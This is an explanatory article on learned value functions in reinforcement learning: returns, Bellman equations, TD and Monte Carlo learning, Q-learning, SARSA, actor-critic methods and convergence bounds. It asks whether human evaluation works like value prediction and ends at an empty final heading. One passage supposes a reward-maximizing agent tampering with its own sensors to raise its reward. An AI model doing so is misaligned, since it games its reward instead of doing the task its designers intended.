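# Learned value functions in reinforcement learning: how agents predict future reward, and whether human evaluation works the same way

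## Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how programs can learn to act well by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, observes what happens, and receives a number, the reward, that measures its success. The reward often comes late. A chess program may get its only reward at the end of a game, thirty moves after the one that decided the result. Most reinforcement learning agents therefore learn from experience to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Researchers call this estimate a learned value function.

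Some writers argue that human feelings and moral intuitions about good and bad are also estimates of future reward, like the outputs of a learned value function. The clarity of this claim depends on what they mean by "value", which has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning and several looser ones outside it.

### The agent and its task

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it in full. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The environment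 determines p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r.

The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future, a requirement called the Markov property. A single video frame of a moving ball does not meet this requirement because it does not show which way the ball is going, whereas two successive frames do show the direction.

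In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a goal at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, but a step left from A hits a wall and leaves it at A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is a single run of the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The agent's policy is to always move right.

Whoever designs a task defines success by choosing the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding the means instead of the end. For example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. The chapter also treats reward as part of the environment, even when the agent's own body computes it, because an agent that could alter its reward at will would have no fixed task. By this convention, an animal's reward comes from inside its body but outside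 its decision-making system.

### Return and discounting

An agent that maximized only the next reward would have no reason to prefer right over left at A or B, where every step pays 0. The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from a moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

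If γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at A in the corridor and moves right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. From B, the rewards are 0 and 1, so the return is 0.9. From C, the only reward is 1, so the return is 1.

Everything in the formula after the first term is γ times the return from the next step, which gives a shorter way to write it:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

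### Value and the Bellman equation

A return belongs to one particular run. Where the policy or the environment involves chance, runs from the same state turn out differently, and what the agent needs is their average. The state value is that average, the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π from then on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, following π]

The action value, or Q-value, fixes the first action too. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

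Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, following π afterwards]

The goal itself has a value of 0, even though the agent is trying to reach it, because value counts only reward still to come, and there is none after the goal.

Averaging both sides of the short formula for the return gives the Bellman equation. It carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed this approach to control problems in the 1950s:

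V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The term inside the sums adds the reward from one possible next step to the discounted value of the state it leads to. The two sums average this total, the first over the actions the policy might take and the second over the next states and rewards that might follow. The value of a state therefore equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

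In the corridor nothing is left to chance, so both sums have a single term, and the values follow by working backward from the goal:

V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × V(C) = 0.9

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.81

These match the returns above. Action values are calculated the same way. At B, stepping right has a Q-value of 0.9. Stepping left takes the agent to A, and it then continues right as before, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Each Q-value summarizes the long-run consequences of an action, so an agent that has both can pick the better action at B by comparing them, without tracing the path to the goal.

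For any fixed policy in a task like this, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so an agent that knew the environment's probabilities could in principle solve it. This is rarely possible, because the agent usually doesn't know the probabilities, and even when it does, as in backgammon, the calculation can take too long. The game has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving for the best play would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of its day. Agents instead estimate values from experience, most simply by averaging the returns that have followed each state. A learned value function is such an estimate, and its error is the difference between it and the true values.

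### The same reward under another policy

A state's value depends on how the agent moves. The value of 0.9 for B holds for an agent that always moves right. If the agent instead moves left or right with equal probability at each step, the Bellman equation for C becomes V(C) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V(B). A and B have similar equations, and solving the three together gives much lower values. An agent that always moves left never reaches the goal, so its values are all 0.

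| Policy | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Left or right at random | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward is the same in every row.

A larger example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows more clearly how reward and value differ. An agent moves about a grid of 25 squares and gets a reward of −1 whenever it tries to step off the edge. On one special square, any action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a distant square; on another, any action gives a reward of 5 and moves it somewhere else. Under a random policy, again with γ = 0.9, the first special square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best possible policy, with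 the same grid and rewards, the values rise to 24.4 and 19.4 because the agent repeatedly returns to collect the 10.

### Reward, value and utility

In ordinary speech, "how good is it?" can be a question about reward, value or utility, and even people who work with the formulas mix them up. The first practical pitfall listed in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is confusing reward with value.

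Reward is the number that training delivers at each step. The step from A to B delivers 0, whatever anyone expected. A designer can choose a reward badly, but a reward cannot be inaccurate the way a forecast can. Value is a forecast of future reward. Under the always-right policy, B has a value of 0.9 because of a reward that has not yet arrived, so an agent that estimates B's value at 0.6 is off by 0.3.

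Utility comes from decision theory and begins with preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and to gambles among histories. A classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which a single number can represent such preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
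- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: for any option that ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

There is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly if and only if preferences meet all four conditions. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 5 means nothing on its own. The information is in the ranking of outcomes and gambles.

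A ranking of whole histories cannot always be broken down into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues show that it can exactly when the preferences meet one further condition. Adding the same step to the front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which is at most 1 and depends only on that step. The utility of a step followed by a history is then the reward for the step plus γ times the utility of that history, which is the short formula for the return. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, also find that the usual sum of rewards requires more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

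Some goals break the extra condition. Suppose a designer wants the agent to visit B exactly twice before it leaves the corridor. If the reward depends only on the current step, and a detour for a second visit raises the return, then a detour for a third visit raises it further. The designer can't express this goal with such a reward unless the state includes a count of visits.

Researchers also dispute the first of the four conditions. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this rules out goals that are incomparable or that share no common measure. Bowling and colleagues distinguish ranking two options equally from having no ranking at all. A person may be equally happy with an apple or a banana, yet have no ranking of justice and mercy.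 The objection is serious for any theory in which human evaluation predicts a single quantity, but it does not affect the mathematics of tasks like the corridor, where a designer has supplied the reward.

An agent that maximizes utility may also behave differently from one that maximizes reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two idealized chess players. One maximizes a utility function over states of the world and tries to reach a winning position on the board. The other maximizes reward and would try to make its sensors report the highest reward by any means. A value function, as defined above, predicts the reward the agent receives, so it matches the designer's preferences only as far as that reward does.

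### Where the idea came from

Programs scored situations by their prospects before this vocabulary existed. The classic game-playing program combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the evaluation function as giving a board position a number for how good it is. The program uses this number in place of the game's result because search can seldom reach the end of the game.

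*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that improved these scores with experience. The program ran on an IBM 704 and rated positions by a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces. It looked a few moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would try to keep the program's score down, and carried the score of the most likely line back to the current position. One version stored that position with its score. When a later search reached a stored position, it used the stored score, which already reflected several further moves, so the program in effect looked further ahead. Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

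Samuel also ran into the problem that discounting solves. Two kings against one is a winning position in almost any arrangement, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, nearly every move appeared to lead to a win and the scores did not favor the direct route. Samuel had the program reduce a score slightly for each move it was carried back, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. The discount factor does the same in the corridor, where it is the only reason C has a higher value than A.

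A theory of why such methods work came much later. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) credited Samuel with the earliest and best-known use of the approach and observed that nobody had studied it apart from the larger systems that contained it. Sutton treated prediction as a problem in its own right, without a game to win or actions to choose. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. The forecaster can then raise the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton proved, for some special cases, that learning from the difference between successive predictions converges to the correct predictions.

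A value is a prediction, so we can ask how accurate it is. In the corridor, we can easily check the agent's estimate for A by comparing it with the true value, 0.81. In a task with 10²⁰ states, nobody knows the true values, so we need proofs and experiments to judge how far to trust the estimates. It is harder to determine whether human evaluation is this kind of prediction, because no designer has written down a person's reward. Anyone who claims that it is would need to explain what a feeling or a moral intuition predicts, under which policy, and what would show that prediction to be wrong.

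## Learning a table of values from experience

The simplest learned value function is a table with one number for each state. For the corridor, the table has entries for A, B and C, which can all start at 0. As the agent acts, it compares each entry with what happens and moves the entry part of the way toward what it observed.

All the methods for learning such a table share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

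The target is the value suggested by the latest experience. The step size, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. With α = 1, the agent replaces the old estimate with the target. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, so one unlucky run has little effect, but learning takes longer. If the agent uses a step size of 1/n on its nth visit to a state, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far. A constant step size gives more weight to recent targets. With α = 0.5, the latest target makes up half of the estimate, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

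### Waiting for the return or using the next estimate

Monte Carlo methods use the return as the target. The agent finishes the episode, works out the return that followed each state, and then updates:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

Temporal-difference (TD) methods update sooner. One step after leaving a state, the agent knows the reward Rₜ₊₁ and the next state, and its table already holds an estimate of what will follow from there. The return equals Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the agent can put its estimate V(Sₜ₊₁) in place of the unknown Gₜ₊₁:

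V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

This is TD(0), the simplest TD method. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, written δₜ (delta). Bootstrapping means updating one estimate toward a target that contains another estimate.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the difference with a drive home, where the "reward" is the number of minutes that pass and there is no discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to need 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects to need another 10. The drive from the highway exit takes 23 minutes in total. With a step size of ½, the Monte Carlo method raises the estimate for the highway exit by 4 minutes, half of the 8-minute error, but only once the driver is home. TD(0) raises it by 2.5 minutes while the driver is still behind the truck, because the 10 minutes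 elapsed plus the 10 still expected are 5 more than the original estimate.

Suppose the agent in the corridor always moves right, with a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the first episode, the returns are 0.81 from A, 0.9 from B and 1 from C. Monte Carlo moves each entry halfway from 0 to its return, which gives 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. TD(0) changes only the entry for C, which rises to 0.5 because the step from C gives a reward. The steps from A and B give no reward and lead to states whose estimates are still 0, so their targets are 0 and their entries do not change.

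In the second episode, B leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5. The target for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B's estimate rises to 0.225. A's estimate stays at 0 because the agent updated A before B. In the third episode, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, so A's estimate rises to about 0.101.

| Episodes | Monte Carlo: A | B | C | TD(0): A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
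| 2 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.875 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Under TD(0), value spreads backward from the goal by one square per episode. In a corridor of 100 squares, the first square would keep its starting value for 99 episodes.

Monte Carlo does better here because nothing in the corridor is random, so a single return equals the true value. In most tasks, a return includes the randomness of every step that follows, while a TD target includes the randomness of only one step, plus an estimate based on many earlier runs. Sutton and Barto compared the two methods on a random walk over five states in a row. Each episode began in the middle, each step went left or right with equal probability, and the only reward was 1 for leaving at the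 right-hand end. Averaged over 100 runs, TD(0) had a consistently lower error than Monte Carlo. They also noted that nobody had proved either method faster in general. TD(0) has the further advantage of working in tasks that never end, where a Monte Carlo agent never gets a complete return to learn from.

### Two answers from the same data

The methods can disagree even when they have the same data and unlimited time to study it. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent has recorded eight episodes and will get no more:

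- One episode started in A, moved to B with a reward of 0, and ended with another reward of 0.
- Six episodes started in B and ended at once with a reward of 1.
- One episode started in B and ended at once with a reward of 0.

There is no discounting. The agent left B eight times and received a reward of 1 on six of those occasions, so Monte Carlo and TD(0) both give V(B) = 0.75. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0 and TD(0) gives 0.75.

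The agent reaches these answers by learning in batches. It goes through all eight episodes, adds up the changes from its update rule, applies the total to the table, and repeats until the table stops changing, which happens when the errors for each state sum to zero. For Monte Carlo, V(A) must then equal the average return that followed A, which is 0 because the only such return was 0. For TD(0), V(A) must equal the average sum of the reward on leaving A and the value of the next state. The agent left A once, with a reward of 0, and arrived in B, so V(A) = 0 + V(B) = 0.75.

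The Monte Carlo answer fits the recorded returns as closely as any table can. The TD answer is the correct value in the environment model that best fits the data, where A always leads to B and B gives a reward of 1 three times out of four. TD(0) finds this answer without building the model. For a task with n states, the model could take about n² numbers to store and about n³ operations to solve, while TD(0) stores only n numbers.

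The TD answer assumes that B is a Markov state, so that what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. If so, the seven episodes that started in B are also evidence about A, and 0.75 is the better prediction for future episodes. Monte Carlo does not need this assumption, but it estimates A's value from a single episode.

The assumption can fail. Suppose each state is a single video frame of a moving ball. The ball might always be moving away from the target when it reaches B from A, but usually toward it when an episode starts in B. The true value of A could then be 0, but TD(0) would still rate A too highly, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

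An agent can rate A at 0.75 without ever having received a reward after visiting A, because its estimate comes entirely from what it has learned about B. A theory that treats human evaluations as learned values can therefore allow for people strongly valuing something that has never led to a reward, if it resembles the start of a path to something that has.

### Between one step and the whole episode

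An agent can also wait for a few rewards and then use its table for the rest. The n-step return adds up n actual rewards and ends with an estimate:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, this is the TD(0) target. If n is large enough to reach the end of the episode, it is the full return. In the corridor, a two-step method would raise B to 0.45 and C to 0.5 in the first episode and leave A at 0.

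A larger n makes the target less dependent on the agent's own table. The largest error in the expected n-step return is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the table. But each extra reward also adds randomness to the target. When Sutton and Barto tried many values of n on a 19-state random walk, intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first ten episodes.

TD(λ) avoids having to choose one n by mixing all of them. Its target is the λ-return, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1:

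Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

The weights add up to 1. Every n-step return that reaches the end of the episode equals the full return, so the full return gets all the remaining weight. From A in the corridor with λ = 0.5, the one-step return has a weight of 0.5, the two-step return 0.25 and the full return 0.25.

An agent that computed this target directly would have to wait for the end of the episode. TD(λ) gets nearly the same result as it goes along by keeping a second number for each state, the eligibility trace e(s), which records how recently the agent was there. At each step, the agent multiplies every trace by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then applies the latest TD error to the whole table, in proportion to the traces:

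V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s), for every state s

In the first corridor episode, the only nonzero TD error comes at the last step, where δ = 1. If λ = 0.5, the traces at that step are 1 for C, 0.45 for B and 0.45² ≈ 0.203 for A. With a step size of 0.5, each state's value rises by half its trace.

| After one episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, the same as TD(0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
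| λ = 1, the same as Monte Carlo | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

TD(0) needs three episodes to raise A to 0.101, and TD(0.5) does it in one.

The traces work because the Monte Carlo error is a sum of TD errors. As long as the table does not change during the episode,

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, a state's estimated value receives every term of this sum in full as the episode unfolds. With a smaller λ, each later term shrinks by another factor of λ, so a surprise many steps later hardly affects the estimate. Intermediate values of λ also worked best on the 19-state walk.

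### Learning which action to take

The methods above estimate the values of a policy but do not change it. To choose better actions, the agent can instead store Q-values, with one entry for each state-action pair. The corridor then needs six entries. If the agent always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never find out whether an action it had underrated was better. A common solution is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) policy, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value.

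SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, applies the TD(0) update to these pairs:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The name lists what the update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the value of the next action with the highest value available in the next state:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

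The two updates differ when the agent explores. Suppose the table for the corridor already holds the correct values for the best policy, so at C stepping right has a Q-value of 1 and stepping left has 0.81. The agent steps right from B to C, then randomly steps left. SARSA's target for stepping right at B is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because it uses the value of the action the agent took at C. The Q-learning target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whichever action the agent takes there.

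SARSA learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random steps. Q-learning learns the values of the best policy from actions chosen by a different policy, so it is a form of off-policy learning.

Sutton and Barto compare a Q-learning agent and a SARSA agent in a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1. Stepping off the edge has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both agents took a random action a tenth of the time. The Q-learning agent learned the values of the best route, right along the edge, and its random actions sometimes took it over the edge. The SARSA agent learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward per episode. If the agents gradually stopped taking random actions, both would arrive at the best route.

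Both tables in this example are correct, because each predicts the returns of a different policy. The SARSA agent's values differ from those of the best policy by the reward it expects to lose through its own random steps, so an observer who checked them against the best policy would mistake that difference for error. Similarly, we cannot call a person's fear of cliff edges exaggerated until we know whether it predicts what happens to someone who never stumbles or to someone who sometimes does.

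An actor-critic agent keeps the values and the policy apart. The critic is a table of state values, which the agent updates with TD(0). The actor is the policy. In a simple version, it stores a preference H(s, a) for each action in each state and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a|s) = e^H(s, a) / Σ e^H(s, b)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. After each step, the same TD error updates both parts:

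V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

H(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← H(Sₜ, Aₜ) + βδₜ[1 − π(Aₜ|Sₜ)]

H(Sₜ, b) ← H(Sₜ, b) − βδₜπ(b|Sₜ), for every other action b

β (beta) is the actor's step size. A positive TD error makes the action more likely, and a negative one less likely. In episodes with discounting, the full algorithm also multiplies the changes to the preferences by γᵗ, which is 1 on the first step.

Suppose an episode starts at C with every number at 0 and both step sizes at 0.5, and the agent steps right. The TD error is 1. V(C) rises to 0.5, the preference for right rises to 0.25 and the preference for left falls to −0.25. The probability of stepping right goes from 50% to about 62%. If the agent steps right from C again in the next episode, the reward is the same but the TD error is 0.5, because the critic now predicts part of the reward. As the critic's prediction of a reward becomes more accurate, that reward changes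 the policy less.

When the critic's values are correct, the average TD error after an action equals Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state. The actor can also learn from the full return minus V(s). This avoids errors from bootstrapping, but the signal is noisier and arrives only at the end of the episode. Some neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons carry a signal like the TD error.

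### When the table converges to the true values

TD methods correct guesses with other guesses, so it is not obvious that they ever reach the true values. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the core of the argument that they do. The argument first assumes that the agent knows the environment's probabilities and updates every entry at once, replacing V(s) with the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The expected reward is exact, so the only error in the new entry is γ times an average of the old errors. That average cannot be larger than the largest old error, so each round shrinks the worst error in the table to at most γ times its previous size. In the corridor, starting from zero, the worst error goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, then to 0.

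An agent that learns from experience updates only the state it is in, and it uses one sampled outcome in place of the average. Its table still converges to the true values, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- Separate entries: there are finitely many states and actions, each state has the Markov property, and each entry can change without affecting the others.
- Enough visits: the agent keeps returning to every state or, for Q-values, keeps trying every action in every state.
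- Shrinking steps: the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- A fixed environment: the probabilities and rewards stay the same. For state values, the policy has to stay the same too.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, because the step sizes used on those tries must add up to infinity for each pair. In the corridor, an agent that always moves right never updates its Q-values for moving left, so they keep their starting values however long it runs.

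The step sizes have to be large enough in total to overcome any bad starting value, but they also have to shrink enough for the effects of chance to die out. A step size of 1/n meets both requirements. A constant step size fails the second, so the estimates never quite settle.

Learning can be slow even when the step sizes meet the conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran TD(0) for 20,000 steps on a task with true values of about 5.34 and 4.31. With a step size of 1/n, the final error was 1.71, ten times the error with a constant step size, which does not guarantee convergence. A step size of 1/n^0.7, which shrinks more slowly but also meets the conditions, had an error of 0.045. The sum of 1/n grows so slowly that the estimates had not moved far enough from their starting point. A step size of 1/n also gives the early targets, which the agent computed from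 an inaccurate table, as much weight as the later ones.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, points to published convergence proofs with serious gaps, including one in a paper whose correction withdrew a major result. Zhang wrote proofs that the proof-checking program Lean could verify, for Q-learning and for a form of TD that includes learning with a table as a special case. The Q-learning proof covers an agent that explores with a fixed policy.

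SARSA is harder to analyze because its policy changes with its Q-values, so the data change as the agent learns. Zhang expects that a machine-checked proof for SARSA would need major changes to the method. A conventional proof from 2000 shows that SARSA reaches the best policy if the agent tries every pair infinitely often and the probability of a random action gradually falls to zero, for example with ε = 1/t. An actor-critic agent poses a similar difficulty because every change to the actor changes the values the critic is trying to learn.

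People often break the conditions on purpose. Sutton and Barto note that applications seldom use shrinking step sizes, partly because most real tasks change over time. If the goal in the corridor moved to the left end after 1,000 episodes, an agent with a step size of 1/n would take thousands more episodes to correct its table. With a constant step size of 0.5, the old returns would lose half their remaining weight at every visit.

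The condition on visits is often impossible to meet. A backgammon program, for example, could never visit every position even once. It has to estimate the values of positions it has never seen, so it usually uses a neural network instead of a table.

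## Values when there are too many states to list

A neural network with a million weights can estimate the value of every backgammon position without storing an entry for each one. It calculates each value from a description of the position, using the same weights every time. Researchers call this function approximation. The agent learns by changing the weights, so an update after one position also changes its estimates for others. One game can improve the estimates for many positions, but correcting the estimate for one position can also cause an error in the estimate for another.

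### Estimates from shared weights

The simplest kind of function approximation describes each state by a list of K numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w_K x_K(s)

Samuel's checkers program scored positions with a weighted sum like this. TD(0) changes each weight in proportion to its feature, using the same TD error as before:

wₖ ← wₖ + αδₜxₖ(Sₜ), for every feature k

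A table is a special case, in which every state has its own feature that equals 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. With any other features, an update after Sₜ changes the estimate for another state s by

αδₜ[x₁(Sₜ)x₁(s) + x₂(Sₜ)x₂(s) + … + x_K(Sₜ)x_K(s)]

The sum in brackets measures how much the two states have in common. If it is 0, the estimate for s stays the same.

Suppose a chess program uses two features, the number of pawns it is ahead and whether its king is exposed (1 if so, 0 if not). The weights start at 0.2 and 0. The program is two pawns ahead with an exposed king, so it estimates a value of 0.4, but it loses the game, for a return of −1. The error is −1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the pawn weight falls by 0.28 to −0.08, and the king weight falls by 0.14 to −0.14. The estimate for the position drops to −0.3, which is closer to the result. After this one game, the program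 also gives a negative value to any position with an exposed king and equal pawns, which is sensible. But it gives a negative value to being a pawn ahead with a safe king too, which is wrong. The program needs more games, including some with a safe king, to learn which feature led to the loss.

In linear methods like this one, a person usually picks the features. A neural network learns them. It passes a description of the state, such as the pixels on a screen, through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer combines the results into a value. The update moves every weight in the direction that would bring the estimate closer to the target:

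w ← w + αδₜ∇V(Sₜ)

Here w stands for all the weights, and ∇V(Sₜ) lists how much the estimate for Sₜ would change with a small change in each weight. These numbers take the place of the features, but they change as the network learns, so two states with little in common at the start of training may have a lot in common later.

Plaat recalls that researchers long considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. In 2013, a simple network learned to play Atari games from the pixels alone. Within a few years, the program AlphaGo, which combined networks with search, had beaten the best human Go players.

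### Two states with one weight

The corridor example shows how sharing a weight affects the estimates. Suppose A keeps its own entry, but B and C share a single weight, w, so the agent must give them the same value. The agent always moves right, and γ is still 0.9. The true values of B and C are 0.9 and 1, so no value of w is right for both.

An agent that fits w to full returns sees a return of 0.9 from B and 1 from C equally often. The value with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.95.

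TD(0) has a different target for B. The step from B has no reward and leads to C, whose estimate is also w, so B's target is 0.9w. C's target is 1. With step sizes that shrink over time, w settles where the two errors cancel:

(0.9w − w) + (1 − w) = 0

This gives w = 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The TD answer is lower because the agent computes B's target from a value for C that is too low. Even if w started at 0.95, B's target would be 0.855 instead of 0.9, which would pull w down.

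| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best fit to full returns | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.041 |
| TD(0) | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.053 |

TD happens to do better for B, but its overall error is larger. It also gives A the wrong value, even though A has its own entry, because A's target depends on the estimate for B.

These errors do not change which action the agent picks if it compares actions by looking one step ahead. At B, stepping right has an estimated value of 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, and stepping left has 0.9 × 0.818 = 0.736. The agent correctly steps right, as it does at A and C.

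### How far TD can be from the best fit

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a limit on how much worse TD can be than the best fit. The result covers linear features and an agent that learns about a fixed policy by following it. The features must not duplicate one another, and the step sizes must shrink in much the same way as for a table. The weights then converge with probability 1, and for TD(0) the final estimates satisfy

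‖V_TD − V‖ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖V_best − V‖

V is the true value function, V_TD is the one that TD(0) settles on, and V_best is the closest to V that any choice of weights can produce. The double bars measure the size of an error across all states:

‖U‖ = √[Σ d(s)U(s)²]

Here d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s under its policy. The norm is therefore a root-mean-square error that weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Later work, such as *A Concentration Bound for TD(0) with Function Approximation* (2023), uses the same norm.

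The proof has two main steps. As with a table, replacing every estimate with its expected TD target shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size, here measured in the weighted norm. The features usually can't represent the result exactly, so the agent has to take the closest fit, but taking the closest fit never moves two value functions further apart. TD(0) settles on the estimates that stay the same when the agent does both. It follows that V_TD is at most γ times as far from V_best as it is from V:

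‖V_TD − V‖ ≤ ‖V_best − V‖ + γ‖V_TD − V‖

Rearranging this gives the bound. The argument holds only if d(s) is how often the agent itself visits each state. With data from another policy, the expected update may not shrink errors in this norm, and the weights can grow without limit.

When γ = 0.9, the bound allows TD(0) to have up to ten times the error of the best fit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a tighter version with a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3. Their theorem is for a task that never ends, but the argument also works for episodes. In the corridor, the ratio is 0.053/0.041, or about 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the original factor is 100 and the tighter one is about 7.

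For TD(λ), the original factor becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the factor is 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and exactly 1 for λ = 1, where the agent learns from full returns. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of the same work, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy took this decrease as a strong hint that a higher λ gives more accurate final estimates. However, learning is often faster with λ below 1, as it was on the 19-state walk.

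The bound depends on how closely the features can represent the true values. TD finds the true values if some choice of weights gives them, but its estimates can be poor if every choice is poor. The bound also limits only the average error, so the estimate for a state the agent seldom visits can be far off. Neural networks have no general guarantee of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the lack of global convergence guarantees when values aren't stored in a table among the main weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

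### Why error remains

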